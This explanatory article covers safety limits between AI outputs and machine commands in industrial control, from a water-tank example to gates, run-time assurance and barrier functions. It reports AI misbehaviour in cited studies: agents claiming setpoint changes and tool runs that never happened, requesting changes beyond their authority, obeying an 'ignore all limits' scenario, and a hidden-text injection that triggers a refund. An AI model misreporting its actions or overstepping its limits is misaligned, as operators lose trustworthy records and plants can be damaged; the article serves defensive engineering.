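# Safety limits between AI outputs and machine commands in safety-critical control systems

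## How an AI output becomes a command to a machine

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as refinery valves, a water utility's pumps, railway signals or the ventilation in an office block. Control engineers call the thing being controlled the "plant", whether it is a factory process, a vehicle or a robot. Simple algorithms and human operators have long made most of the decisions in these systems. AI models now make or suggest some of those decisions, and the models' mistakes can damage equipment or injure people.

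An AI model outputs text, a number or a short sequence of robot movements, which something else has to turn into an instruction the equipment can carry out. The command layer is the software or hardware that receives the output and determines which command, if any, reaches the plant. Safety limits at this point define an allowed set, meaning the commands that the layer will pass. An allowed set can be fixed, or it can change with the state of the plant, as a safe speed for a car changes with the distance to the car in front.

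### The control loop and its protections

Most operational technology (OT) is built from control loops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes their parts in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries it out.

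Suppose a water tank has a base of 1 square metre and overflows when the water is 2.0 metres deep. The water is now 1.8 metres deep, and 0.1 cubic metres flow out each minute. A flow meter on the inlet pipe is the sensor, and the inlet valve is the actuator. The setpoint is the controller's target inflow, in cubic metres per minute. Control loops are often nested, so a slower loop might use the water level to calculate the setpoint for the inflow loop. An AI model or an operator at a screen can choose the setpoint instead.

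The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program with logic, timers, counters and feedback control. In larger plants, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many controllers and collects their readings, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. The loops run on cycles from milliseconds to minutes. A language model that needs several seconds to answer can therefore choose a setpoint for the tank, but it could not run a loop that corrects a motor a hundred times a second.

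Plants also have protections that do not depend on good setpoints. An interlock is a fixed rule in the control system that blocks or trips equipment when a set condition is met. On the tank, it might be a float switch near the rim that shuts the inlet valve whatever the setpoint. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and serves only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Traditionally, the SIS shared nothing with the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one could not spread to the other. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data, but the safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems.

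*OperAItor* (2026), an experiment in which a language model helps operate a simulated chemical process, keeps this separation. Its simulated SIS has eleven interlocks, whose logic runs independently of the model's decisions. The interlocks read the true state of the simulated process, while the ordinary control system gets measurements that may be noisy or biased, so a bad sensor can cause control errors without impairing the protection. No real plant can copy this arrangement exactly, because a real SIS also relies on sensors. The protective responses were also defined for the benchmark rather than derived from a formal hazard study. The simulation does include one realistic weakness, in that a vent fault can keep the discharge below the rate an interlock calls for, even when the interlock orders the valve fully open.

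### One proposal, from model to valve

Suppose a language model must keep the tank well supplied. From the readings, it produces the sentence "Set the inflow to 0.5 cubic metres a minute." Water leaves at 0.1 cubic metres a minute, so on a base of 1 square metre the level would rise by 0.4 metres a minute, and the remaining 0.2 metres of space would fill in 30 seconds. On another run, the model might have produced a harmless sentence from the same readings, because developers usually build some randomness into text generation.

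At this stage, the model's output is only text. A program then parses it to extract the point to change, the new value and the unit, and builds a structured request. A PLC may hold a flow rate as a raw integer at a numbered address, so somebody has to record what the integer stands for. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) measured how much such labels matter by giving four language models nine reading and diagnosis tasks from the records of a real air-handling plant. When the models received names, units and quality flags rather than just addresses and raw integers, the share of trials in which they avoided the most tempting misjudgment rose by 54.6 percentage points.

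The interface can also limit which actions a model can request. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers laboratories where visiting researchers share large instruments, recommends wrapping routine procedures as tested scripts or tools. The agent picks a procedure and supplies parameters within bounds, and ordinary code then determines the sequence of low-level operations.

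A request can be well formed and still be wrong to carry out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates the model's output, the agent's decision to adopt it, and the action that follows. It argues that each needs its own control, and that a system that passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command has no governance at all. In its example, from a revenue office, hidden text in a scanned attachment calls for a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment faithfully, another drafts the closure of the case and requests the refund, and the last is able to pay it. Every component works as its builders intended. The same chain would start a pump if the last agent controlled one instead of a payment system.

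In the tank example, the command layer receives the request for an inflow of 0.5 and checks it against the water level. If the layer passes the request, the PLC takes 0.5 as its new setpoint and opens the inlet valve until the flow meter shows that value. An inflow of 0.5 is ordinary when the tank is half empty but dangerous at the current water level. The PLC's flow loop does not prevent it, because the loop regulates only the flow and does not take the level into account.

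The last step, from controller to actuator, can also go wrong: a valve may stick or open further than commanded. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI that acts in digital and physical settings, therefore recommends evaluating the plan, the device's execution and the safety of the whole system separately. Separate evaluations can distinguish a controller that is unable to carry out a sound plan from a robot that accurately carries out a bad one.

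### The check in symbols

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) offers a compact notation for the command layer's task. The review's central argument is that existing methods leave a gap between models and machines. That argument calls for some caution because Or founded and runs STATE16, a company with an interest in the subject. The notation does not depend on the argument and stays close to established control theory.

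A model receives observations and a goal, and proposes an action *a*. The command layer works from a state estimate *s*, which is what the system believes about the plant from its sensors and which may differ from the truth. The layer also has a set of constraints. Each is a function *c*(*a*, *s*) that is zero or negative when the action is acceptable in that state and positive when it is not. An action belongs to the allowed set if every constraint satisfies

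*c*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0.

For the tank, *s* is the level in metres and *a* is the inflow in cubic metres a minute. Suppose the command layer holds each command for one minute. One cubic metre of water adds one metre of depth on this base, so the level at the end of the minute is *s* + (*a* − 0.1), and the constraint against overflow is

*c*(*a*, *s*) = *s* + (*a* − 0.1) − 2.0 ≤ 0.

With *s* = 1.8 and *a* = 0.5, the function equals 0.2. The constraint fails because the tank's walls would have to be 0.2 metres higher to hold the water.

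The same form of constraint applies to a moving robot. In Or's example, a warehouse robot travels towards a pallet at 1.2 metres a second. It covers 0.30 metres during the 0.25-second delay between sensing and control, then another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. Adding a safety margin of 0.20 metres gives a stopping distance of 0.95 metres. If something blocks the robot's view and only 0.8 metres can reliably be counted as clear, the constraint fails by 0.15 metres. The model may still assign high confidence to its route, but that confidence comes from its own computation and carries no information about what is behind the obstruction.

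Other safeguards could easily miss this case. A filter for harmful instructions would pass the order to move to a pallet, because the order is harmless. A low-level motor controller that relies on an out-of-date map would accept the speed. Only a check that compares the proposed motion with the quality of the robot's current information would catch the problem.

Or gives the command layer five possible decisions. It can authorise the proposal, which in the tank example means a spill. It can modify the proposal and send the PLC an inflow smaller than 0.5. It can block the proposal, which would normally leave the previous setpoint in force. Blocking is only as safe as that setpoint. If the tank was already filling at 0.3 cubic metres a minute, it will still reach the rim in one minute. The command layer can also fall back, which means a safe stop or a handover to a simpler fallback controller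 that engineers have verified beforehand. Finally, it can escalate to a person, who then needs enough time to act.

Real designs combine these decisions. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that respond to faults in process plants. Software checks each recovery plan against interlocks, operating limits and process dynamics before the plan is executed. If a check fails, the workflow can prompt the model again, and a safety fallback takes over if no plan passes.

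Training-time safety uses data, rewards or penalties to change the model so that it makes dangerous proposals less often. A limit in the command layer determines what happens to a dangerous proposal after the model makes it, without changing the model.

### Where AI sits in plants today

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries, sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model. This widely used model ranks a company's equipment and networks by their distance from the physical process.

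| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
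| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant data together with business data |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or classify, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the company has exported from the plant's network. Many of these uses only inform people. For example, when a model predicts that a generator will fail next month, the person who decides whether to schedule a repair takes the place of a command layer.

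Robots fit the scheme less well because few steps may separate the model from the motors. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to Or's review. There may be no operator between the model's output and the robot arm, and only a fraction of a second for a check.

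Experiments in 2026 have also brought language models closer to industrial equipment. Joo and Kim let agents write setpoints to their working, PLC-controlled air-handling plant through a layer of fixed checks. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an assistant that writes programs for the PLC of a demonstration machine that sorts coloured metal discs on a conveyor belt. The assistant has four levels of access, from plain advice up to deployment on the PLC, which requires an engineer's explicit confirmation. A bad program has further-reaching effects than a bad setpoint because it alters the controller itself instead of giving a sound controller the wrong target. A command layer that checks only setpoints would not catch a bad program.

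Plans at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are more gradual. The *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant that would at first only read measurements, alarm histories and documents. Later it could propose commands from a short, pre-approved list, such as resetting certain circuit boards, with limits on each command's parameters. The operator would see a justification and a preview of the low-level operations before confirming, and the control software would still block the command if the state of the equipment ruled it out. All three projects are at research sites, so they are weak evidence of how often language models control commercial plants directly.

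### Four views on where safety belongs

Engineers and researchers disagree about which part of the path from model to machine should provide most of the safety. Some would use a gate outside the model that accepts or refuses each proposal according to fixed lists, ranges and interlocks that people wrote in advance. Others would use a safety filter that computes the limits from the physics of the plant, predicts how the plant will move, and passes, changes or replaces the proposal accordingly. A third group would train the model to be safe, so that it seldom makes the proposal for 0.5 cubic metres a minute. Many operators, and the government agencies that advise them, would have a person approve important commands before they reach the plant.

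## The case for fixed rules outside the model

A gate for the water tank could be a few lines of ordinary code. It would accept only requests for a new inflow and reject any value below zero or above 0.5 cubic metres a minute. Once the water is deeper than 1.5 metres, it would also reject anything above 0.1, the rate at which water leaves. Each accepted value would last one minute, after which the inflow would return to 0.1 unless the gate had accepted another.

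An engineer can work out what these rules permit without knowing anything about the model. The most dangerous request the gate can accept is 0.5 at a depth of exactly 1.5 metres. The level then rises by 0.4 metres in a minute, to 1.9 metres, and the gate accepts no request that would raise it further. So the tank cannot overflow, provided it starts no higher than 1.9 metres, the level sensor and the valve work, and 0.1 cubic metres leave each minute. The proof holds even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker controls it.

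The gate reads only a number and a unit, so it never receives the model's reasons, however persuasive they are. A reviewer can read the whole program, and a tester can try it on both sides of every limit. The rules and the proof stay the same when the plant's owner replaces the model, whereas testers would have to re-examine each new version of a safety-trained model. Fixed rules are somewhat less flexible, however. For example, at a depth of 1.6 metres, the gate blocks an inflow of 0.3 for one minute even though it would do no harm.

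### Propose, decide, execute

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) generalizes this argument. It discusses software agents that read papers, search databases and send emails for scientists, but the same reasoning applies to plants.

A language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream proves where a passage came from. Training can teach a model to disregard suspicious passages most of the time. Bhattarai and Vu accept that this lowers the rate of successful attacks, but they deny that it can give a guarantee, because the model's response to a passage still depends on its content, which an attacker chooses. Databases had a similar weakness when programs mixed users' input with commands. The remedy was to send the two through separate channels, which did not depend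 on detecting hostile input.

Bhattarai and Vu treat the model as an untrusted component and place a gate between it and its tools. The model proposes an action by choosing from a finite vocabulary and filling in the parameters. A checker that contains no language model then decides whether the rules allow the action. If they do, trusted code translates the action into a real command and executes it, so the model never writes a raw command for a protected tool.

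In their notation, the gate has a finite set of action types *A*, a type system *T* for the parameters, a set of policy rules *P* and an authorisation function

*σ*: *A* × *T* × Context → {allow, deny}.

The context includes who is making the request and what the session may access. For the tank, *A* would contain only "set inflow", and *T* would require a number in cubic metres a minute. *P* would hold the limits of 0 and 0.5 and the lower limit for a nearly full tank, while the context would include the measured level. A proposal to open a drain valve would fail immediately because that action is not in *A*.

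The theorem states that if *σ* is deterministic, contains no language model and governs every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside *A* or that *σ* denies. This is nearly true by definition, so the practical work is in meeting the conditions.

One condition is complete mediation, an old principle in computer security that every operation must pass through the checkpoint. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared checkpoint for agents that use office and phone software, and limits its guarantee to the actions that pass through it. A plant's owner likewise has to know every connection through which the model could write to a controller, and route each one through the checkpoint.

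The rules also have to be right, because the theorem guarantees that the gate enforces its policy even if the policy is wrong. Bhattarai and Vu separate "authorisation security", which means stopping actions that the agent is not permitted to take, from overall safety, which includes harm from permitted actions. For example, someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. Similarly, the tank can overflow even when the gate applies its policy perfectly. If the outflow pipe is blocked and the gate accepts an inflow of 0.5 at 1.5 metres, the water reaches the rim in one minute, and the inflow of 0.1 that follows spills over.

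Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that good gates are too hard to design. They concede that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe, but reply that a learned safeguard faces the same problem. They add that a gate need only enforce policies that people have written, and those policies can be cautious. This is a fair defence of the gate as an enforcer, but it leaves open whether people can write an adequate policy for a particular plant.

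They also propose targets for testing such gates, but report no results. A gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, and its median decision should take less than 50 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond delay hardly matters for a setpoint that changes every few minutes, but it would last five cycles of a loop that corrects a motor 100 times a second.

### The usual checks, in order

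Joo and Kim built a gate of this kind for their air-handling plant. The agent has a single write path, and the same code handles every command in every run:

1. **Permitted tag.** A tag is a named point in the control system, such as the supply-air temperature setpoint. The layer refuses a command for any tag that is not on the list for the current run.
2. **Permitted range.** In the live runs, the supply-air temperature setpoint had to stay between 15 and 21 °C.
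3. **Recent human action.** The layer checks whether a person has written to the plant recently, which protects an operator's change from being undone by the agent.
4. **Absolute limits.** From here on, the layer applies the same guard that the plant's software uses for all automated setpoint changes, starting with fixed upper and lower limits.
5. **Step size.** A single command may move the setpoint only so far.
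6. **Hourly and cumulative change.** These limits catch a series of small steps that add up to a large one.
7. **Waiting time.** A minimum interval must pass between changes.
8. **Write and read-back.** The layer writes the value and then reads it from the controller to confirm that it arrived.
9. **Log.** The layer records the command, whether it accepted or refused it.

The limits on change over time matter because plants respond slowly. In Joo and Kim's chamber, each degree added to the supply-air setpoint eventually warms the room by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. An agent that rechecks the room temperature after ten minutes will detect almost no effect and may well output another one-degree increase.

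Read-back confirms only that the controller holds the new value. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe failures that can occur after that point. A language model wrote the recipes for their sputtering machine, which deposits thin films in a vacuum chamber. The machine's control software replies as soon as it accepts a request, and if an interlock later refuses that request, the refusal appears only in the event log. The software accepted one badly formed command, discarded it and logged nothing, so a power supply was off when the caller had good reason to treat it as on. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend following every command with a second call that reads the state of the device itself.

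If the connection drops, the caller cannot tell whether the machine carried out the last command. After reconnecting, the software repeats only read requests, because repeating a command could, for example, toggle a valve twice.

### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Joo and Kim's live runs are useful evidence because they were done on real equipment. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber that several research groups use every day. Its machines are commercial ones of the kind that serve industrial dry rooms, and a rotor of moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C.

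The agent could change one setpoint in each run. Joo and Kim told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals. In eight runs, it had to use the humidity setpoint to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to use the supply-air temperature setpoint to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success.

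Sixty-one commands reached the safety layer, which refused 25 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Commands refused |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 (chilled water 11, desiccant rotor 3, fan 1) |
| Cumulative change limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Two more commands were for setpoints that the plant does not expose for writing, and they failed before reaching the layer. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the layer.

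The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after about an hour. The other two began with the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, after other people's daytime experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither run shows whether the target was reachable.

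The 25 refusals can't be counted as 25 accidents averted, because there were no comparison runs without the layer and many of the refused commands were reasonable given what the agent knew. The plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, which probably explains why the agents asked to change the chilled-water setpoint so often. The cumulative limit was also tight for the task. It allowed 3 °C of change in the supply air, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C, which is inside the band but short of the 0.6 °C that the agent had been asked for. One temperature run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance.

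The refusals show that a capable agent can exceed its authority in two out of five commands, even without an attacker, when nobody has told it its limits. They also show that a refusal does not necessarily make a run fail. In one night run, the layer refused a change to the desiccant rotor. Ten seconds later, the agent raised the humidity setpoint instead, and the run succeeded.

The runs tested only part of the gate. All 25 refusals came from the checks on the tag, the step size and the cumulative change. The range, hourly and waiting-time checks refused nothing, and the check for recent human action was never triggered because no person wrote a value to the plant during a run.

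Joo and Kim also found that in at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. In the worst case, a temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its responses during that time described five setpoint changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice the agent saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times its response attributed the discrepancy to the plant.

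With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence available at that moment. With the closed model gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log, rather than the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. This is another argument for a gate, because every command passes through it and it can keep a record that the model has no part in writing.

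### What APEXA's 200 trials counted

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a language-model system that analyses detector data at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. When asked to compare two calibrations, models sometimes returned a full report, with a table of results and file sizes, for commands that had never run. One cause was a network gateway that could drop a model's request without notice. The system now checks in ordinary code whether a tool ran. If a response contains a tool request but no tool ran, the system withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing was executed.

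APEXA can also move motors, and a fixed gate guards them. Before the server sends a motor command, it runs five checks:

- the target lies within the software limits for that motor;
- the limit switches, which mark the physical ends of travel, permit the move;
- the move covers no more than half of the full range of travel;
- the speed is within bounds;
- a "jog", meaning continuous motion, does not last too long.

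Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, such as a target out of range or an instruction to ignore all limits, in which the right outcome was always a refusal. They ran each scenario with four models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, for a total of 200 trials. They counted a violation whenever an unsafe command reached a simulated motor controller. There were no violations when checks outside the model enforced the rules, and 15 when the model was only given the same rules as about 700 tokens of written instructions. Nine of the 15 were very large single moves and four were targets out of range. Every model produced at least one violation.

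The two figures are different kinds of evidence. The 15 measures how models behaved in one pass through the scenarios, and another pass might give 10 or 20. The zero is a property of the code, and Tripathi and colleagues point out that anyone can reproduce it without running a language model. The statistical inference for a sample with no failures, that the true rate is probably below 1.5%, therefore doesn't apply. The rate for the commands in the suite will stay at zero until somebody changes the code. The result gives no information about dangerous commands that none of the five checks covers.

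The suite also contained no legitimate moves, so a gate that refused every move would have scored equally well, and the results cannot show how often this gate would block a scientist's legitimate moves.

An operator who has already worked out the rules can put them in the prompt or in code, and putting them in code takes little more work. In this test, 7.5% of the dangerous commands got through when the rules were only in the prompt.

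### When the rules cover the machine but not the result

Penkov and colleagues used a sputtering machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick or less. Their safety layer is in the control software and has five parts. The server that agents connect to does not start without a particular licence. Each agent needs a key, which belongs to one of three tiers. The site can set a ceiling that lowers every key's tier. The software checks each command against the tier of its key. Finally, in an application of complete mediation, the machine's interlocks apply to the agent's commands on the same path as commands from the operators' panels, so an interlock that would stop a person also stops the agent.

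The tiers are a simple way to build a finite vocabulary. Of the 17 tools, 12 only read information, four let an agent validate, upload, start and abort a recipe, and one sends direct commands to devices. In the experiment, the agent's key did not give access to the direct-command tier, so the agent could command the hardware only through a recipe.

Penkov and colleagues state that nobody tested this layer against deliberate attempts to break it. They contrast this with a trapped-ion group that ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter and found that attackers could evade one stage. The filter rejected none of the 631 legitimate scripts the group also ran. Penkov owns the company that sells the sputtering machine's control software, which is a reason for some caution, although the paper lists 16 defects that the agent's runs exposed, including several in that software.

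Even without an attacker, three mistakes passed every check. The machine ran one complete recipe on an empty holder because an operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor detects whether it is there. The agent applied a deposition rate measured on very thin layers to a much thicker base layer, which came out at about 13 nanometres instead of 19.7. The recipe for the first two mirrors passed validation with no findings, but their layers repeated about every 8.2 nanometres, roughly 20% more than the target of 6.85, because the laboratory's calibration record was out of date.

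A same-day thickness test revealed the bare holder, and X-ray measurements revealed the other two problems. After the agent received the X-ray results for the first mirrors, it corrected its recipe, and the next two mirrors came within 2.26% and 0.79% of the target. Penkov and colleagues had never expected the safety layer to check the film's quality, and a spoiled mirror does not injure anyone. In a chemical plant, though, a batch with the wrong composition may be hazardous as well as wasted.

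A fourth problem came closer to a real failure of the rules. While preparing the agent's instructions, the lead author found that the machine's configuration file swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. Any recipe written from that file would have opened the wrong valve, and the safety layer could not have detected the error because it used the same labels. The author corrected the labels before any run on the real chamber. A short list of rules is easy to inspect, but the inspection must also cover the table that connects each name in the rules to a piece of equipment.

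### Cooling data centres and other buildings

The best-known industrial use of AI control behind fixed limits is in Google's data centres, and it predates language-model agents. In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling systems. Operators reviewed the recommendations and applied them by hand, which they found took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly.

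Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against constraints the operators had written. It then sent the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch off AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would take over.

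Google kept the system within narrower operating limits than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. This is the company's own account and includes no count of refused actions or returns to the ordinary rules, so it is better evidence that a tightly limited AI can be useful than that the limits were sufficient.

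Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that AI is increasingly common in data-centre cooling, and that operators still cite the savings of up to 40% that Google reported in 2016, even though reported savings are often not comparable. Some new products send no commands. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Aligned Data Centres is adopting AI agents as a "read-only" layer that looks for early signs of faults and advises staff.

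DeepMind and Google later worked with the equipment maker Trane to apply the method in other people's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. As in the data centres, the building's own control system checked each action and could modify it before it reached the equipment.

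The system in these trials had 59 constraints on its actions, each of which limited a command or a combination of commands. The software considered only actions that met all 59, which guaranteed that it would never break one. Writing the constraints was harder than enforcing them. Building managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and no action satisfied them all, so the engineers had to ask the managers which ones were necessary.

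Another 24 constraints applied to what the sensors would read later, such as the highest value that a water temperature would reach. For these, the software used a group of neural networks to predict the result of each candidate action. It kept an action only if

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* here measures how much the networks disagree, *α* sets the degree of caution and *u* is the limit. The readings stayed within their limits most of the time, at a rate similar to that of the conventional controller, but Luo and colleagues could offer no guarantee. A program can inspect a command before sending it. To keep a future temperature within bounds, it also needs a prediction of how the plant will respond, and the limit holds only as well as the prediction does.

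## The case for limits computed from the physics of the plant

A safety filter makes such predictions from a model of the plant and recomputes the allowed set as conditions change. Suppose a gate instead allowed any inflow to the water tank from 0 to 0.6 cubic metres a minute, whatever the depth. It would pass the proposed 0.5, and at a depth of 1.8 metres the tank would overflow after 30 seconds. A fixed range that was safe at every depth would have to stop at 0.1, the rate at which water leaves, and then the tank would never fill.

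So the fixed range is too loose near the rim and too tight far from it. The table compares the fixed range with a limit of 0.1 + 0.5 × (2.0 − depth), which changes with depth.

| Depth (metres) | Highest inflow, fixed range | Highest inflow, moving limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An engineer can approximate the moving limit by adding fixed rules, such as the earlier gate's stricter inflow limit when the level is above 1.5 metres. But that gate blocked an inflow of 0.3 at 1.6 metres, which the moving limit allows. At exactly 1.5 metres, the moving limit is the stricter of the two, allowing only 0.35 where the gate accepted 0.5.

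The tank has only one quantity to watch, but fixed ranges do worse when the danger depends on several. Whether a robot can safely travel at 1.2 metres a second depends on how far away the nearest obstacle is and how hard the robot can brake. A fixed speed limit has to be set for the worst case of both, so it slows the robot everywhere, even though only a few places require it.

### An untrusted controller with a verified fallback

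Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for monitoring an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the main designs. One is the Simplex architecture, which adds three parts to the untrusted controller: a monitor that checks for approaching danger, a fallback controller, and a switch that selects which controller controls the plant.

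In its basic form, the monitor calculates where a proposed command would leave the plant one step later. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the switch passes the command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately.

For the tank, the fallback could be an inflow of 0.1, which holds the level steady. Suppose each command lasts one minute. At a depth of 1.4 metres, the model's proposed inflow of 0.5 would raise the water to 1.8 metres, where the fallback could still hold it, so the monitor allows the command. When the model proposes 0.5 again at 1.8 metres, the monitor predicts a depth of 2.2 metres and sends the plant 0.1 instead.

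The plant starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the switch passes only commands that lead to another such state, so the fallback is always available. This proof does not depend on the untrusted controller, which can be a neural network, a language model or a person. As with a fixed gate, engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace the model. Hobbs and colleagues add that the check is usually easier to verify than the controller, because it does not have to evaluate how well the plant performs its task.

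The monitor must check whether the fallback would work from a given state. Engineers can compute in advance the whole region of states from which it would work, so the monitor only has to make a quick comparison during operation. For complicated plants, computing that region may be intractable, or the result may be much smaller than the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation, starting from the predicted state, and confirm that it brings the plant to a known resting state. This is easier to set up, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

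The safe fallback depends on the machine. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft can settle into an orbit that stays away from its neighbour.

Even the fallback controller can be unverified if the monitor uses simulation to check each escape route the controller suggests. The monitor stores the latest route that passes, and the plant follows it if the controller fails to find a new one. The monitor and the plant model must then be verified instead.

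A practical weakness of Simplex is that it switches abruptly. At 1.8 metres the tank gets 0.1 when 0.2 would have been safe for the next minute. A plant close to the boundary may also switch back and forth between controllers, which can wear out actuators and disturb the plant's other operations. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the job. The extra parts cost money, can fail, and give an attacker more to target.

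### Changing a command as little as possible

A gentler filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Control engineers define "safe" here by distinguishing two sets of states that are easy to confuse.

The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For the warehouse robot in Or's example, that means every state in which it has not hit anything. At 1.2 metres a second, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop. If it is moving at that speed with an obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, it is still in the constraint set but is no longer safe, because braking cannot prevent a collision.

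A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the plant, once inside, never leaves. Engineers call this property forward invariance. In symbols, a set *C* is forward invariant if

*s*(0) ∈ *C* implies *s*(*t*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ 0,

where *s*(*t*) is the state at time *t*. The property belongs to the plant and its controller together. The set of depths up to 2.0 metres is not forward invariant if the model controls the valve directly, but a suitable filter can make it so.

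It is usually easy to find some safe set, but difficult to find one large enough for useful work. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) observe in *The Safety Filter* that a robot that never moves will never drive into anything, though it may be of little use to its buyer. They also recall early self-driving cars that failed to merge into moderate traffic and left the highway by the off-ramp. If engineers knew the largest possible safe set, they could build what Hsu and colleagues call a perfect safety filter, which would change a command only when that command would take the plant out of the set at the next step.

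#### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions are a practical way to build a filter around a safe set. The engineer chooses a function *h*(*s*) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, *h* can be the space left below the rim:

*h*(*s*) = 2.0 − *s*.

The plant stays in the set if *h* never falls when it is at zero. A rule that acted only at that moment would be of little use in practice, because it would intervene at the last instant. The barrier condition therefore restricts the rate of change throughout the set:

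d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* *h*(*s*),

where *k* is a positive constant. The remaining space may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much is left. Near the boundary it can hardly shrink at all. (The general condition allows any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero in place of *k* *h*.)

The tank's level rises at *a* − 0.1 metres a minute, so the remaining space changes at 0.1 − *a*. With *k* = 0.5 per minute, the condition becomes

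0.1 − *a* ≥ −0.5 × (2.0 − *s*),

which rearranges to

*a* ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × (2.0 − *s*).

At a depth of 1.8 metres, the cap is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The filter picks the inflow within the cap that is closest to the model's proposal. A proposal of 0.15 passes unchanged, and one of 0.5 is reduced to 0.2. For a plant with several inputs, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step, minimising the squared distance between the proposed and actual commands.

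If the model keeps asking for 0.5, the depth follows the curve

*s*(*t*) = 2.0 − 0.2*e*<sup>−0.5*t*</sup>,

with *t* in minutes. It reaches about 1.88 metres after one minute, 1.93 after two and 1.98 after five. It approaches 2.0 but never passes it.

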